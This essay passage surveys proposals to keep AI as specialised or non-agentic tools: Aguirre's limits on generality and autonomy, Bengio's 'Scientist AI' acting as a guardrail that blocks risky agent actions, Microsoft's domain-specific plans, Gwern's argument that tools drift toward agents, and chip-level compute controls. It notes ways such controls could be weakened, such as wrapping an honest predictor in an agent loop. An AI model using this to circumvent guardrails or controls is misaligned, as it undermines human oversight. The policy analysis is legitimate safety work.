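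This plan would allow specialised systems as well as general ones that stay under human direction. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. He would still watch some narrow tools closely, and suggests a higher tier for an expert virology system even if it only answers questions.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious technical alternative, a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by estimating probabilities under those theories, and reports how uncertain its answers are.

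They suggest three uses for it: to help human scientists, to help build more advanced AI safely, and to act as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm. If the limit were 1% and the estimate for deleting a set of files were 3%, the guardrail would block the deletion.

A prediction can change what happens, for example if an election forecast persuades people not to vote. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has one best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution.

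Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case that July. Mathematics can describe the predictor developers are aiming for, but a real network only approximates it, so the argument also depends on how close training gets. Somebody could also turn an honest predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

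Like Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI is meant to have very broad knowledge. Bengio and colleagues mention narrow expertise as another way to reduce risk, alongside limiting what a system can do and how far ahead it can plan. If their project succeeded, AI would become less autonomous but not necessarily more specialised.

### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

Microsoft's stated aim is closer to specialisation. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that outperform people on particular problems and stay within limits, in contrast to an unbounded, highly autonomous intelligence. Medicine was one of his main examples.

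That June, Microsoft had reported a diagnostic system that asked for a patient's history, ordered tests step by step, and reached the right diagnosis in about 85% of 304 difficult published cases. A group of 21 doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in practice. The product was specialised but relied on a general model for its intelligence, and it got its best result by coordinating several roles played by OpenAI's o3.

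Microsoft also released its own general language model in 2025 and continued to sell OpenAI's models. Its aim therefore applies to some of its products and doesn't commit the company to stop developing general ones.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons to expect systems that only advise people to give way to systems that act for them. The first is economic. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination, so a system that takes them there is more useful. Waiting for human approval also slows a process down, which is why Carlsmith expected competition to push people out. Keeping a person involved may not add much safety either. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as partners, the people once improved the computer's play, but from about 2007 they increasingly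 lost games through their own mistakes.

Branwen also argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can pick the most informative data, decide how long to think about a problem and run an experiment when it is unsure. He adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two, and later events have supported it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. In the argument about learning, Branwen stretches the word "action" to include a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, but making such choices doesn't give a system that reads scans the ability to send an email. A developer could use many of these techniques and still have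 a person approve anything that affects the outside world.

Competition does not always favour agents, either. Weather services compete on the accuracy of their forecasts, and the ability to spend money would not make a model's forecasts more accurate. Laws can also change what is profitable, as Aguirre's liability rules are meant to do. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

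### Defining and checking a limit

A legal limit on generality needs a definition that a court can apply. Aguirre defines strong generality as a wide range of uses, good performance on tasks the developer did not train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. He excludes AlphaFold, whereas Bengio's group counted the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. A company facing strict liability would have good reason to dispute how its system was classified in such cases.

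Autonomy is at least as hard to define, because it depends on the software around a model. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but his definition includes systems that people can easily adapt to carry out many-step tasks. Developers adapted language models in this way by connecting them to tools. He admits that increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive.

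Computing power is much easier to measure. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips. For example, a chip could refuse to run without a regularly renewed licence, or connect only to approved chips. An inspector could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. If the reply arrived within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the inspector, since no signal travels faster than light.

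But a limit on computing power does not directly limit generality, and its effect weakens as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, regulators would have to lower the training limit from 10²⁷ to about 6 × 10²⁵ within three years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. He accepts that they might have to do this, or rely on direct tests of risk instead.

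### What people would give up

Aguirre believes that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, because human scientists would use them to do better work. He concedes that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and still enjoy its benefits, while a catastrophe would be permanent.

About 60 million people die each year, so hundreds of millions would die during a ten-year delay in developing AGI, and earlier cures might have saved some of them. The number depends on how much faster AGI would advance medicine than specialised tools and human researchers would, which nobody knows. Laboratory work and clinical trials would still take time if AGI proposed the drugs. The case for waiting also depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is.

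### Signs of a turn

If cost pushed AI development back towards specialised systems, companies would give a larger share of their work to small or purpose-built models. A better sign of this change would be a growing share of training budgets going to systems built separately for each task, as weather forecasting systems are. Wider use of small models would not be enough evidence by itself, because most of them are derived from general ones.

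The available evidence points against a return to specialised systems. The Nvidia researchers, who favour small models, acknowledge that large general models dominate the design of agents and that each new generation continues the pattern. They blame past investment, tests that reward generality and a lack of publicity. They may be right about the causes, but the change had not happened by 2025. Specialised products are multiplying in fields such as radiology, but there is no sign that they are drawing money away from general models.

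Spending on deliberate alternatives is tiny by comparison. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million in total, while Aguirre puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be more than 5,000 times LawZero's total.

Returning to specialised systems by agreement would require a binding limit on how general or autonomous a model may be, a way to check compliance, and the participation of at least the United States and China. Neither Europe's AI Act nor California's law sets such a limit. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejects the hope of some slowdown supporters that companies would welcome a limit if it bound their rivals too. He argues that many of those involved either don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them, and would not want to slow down at all.
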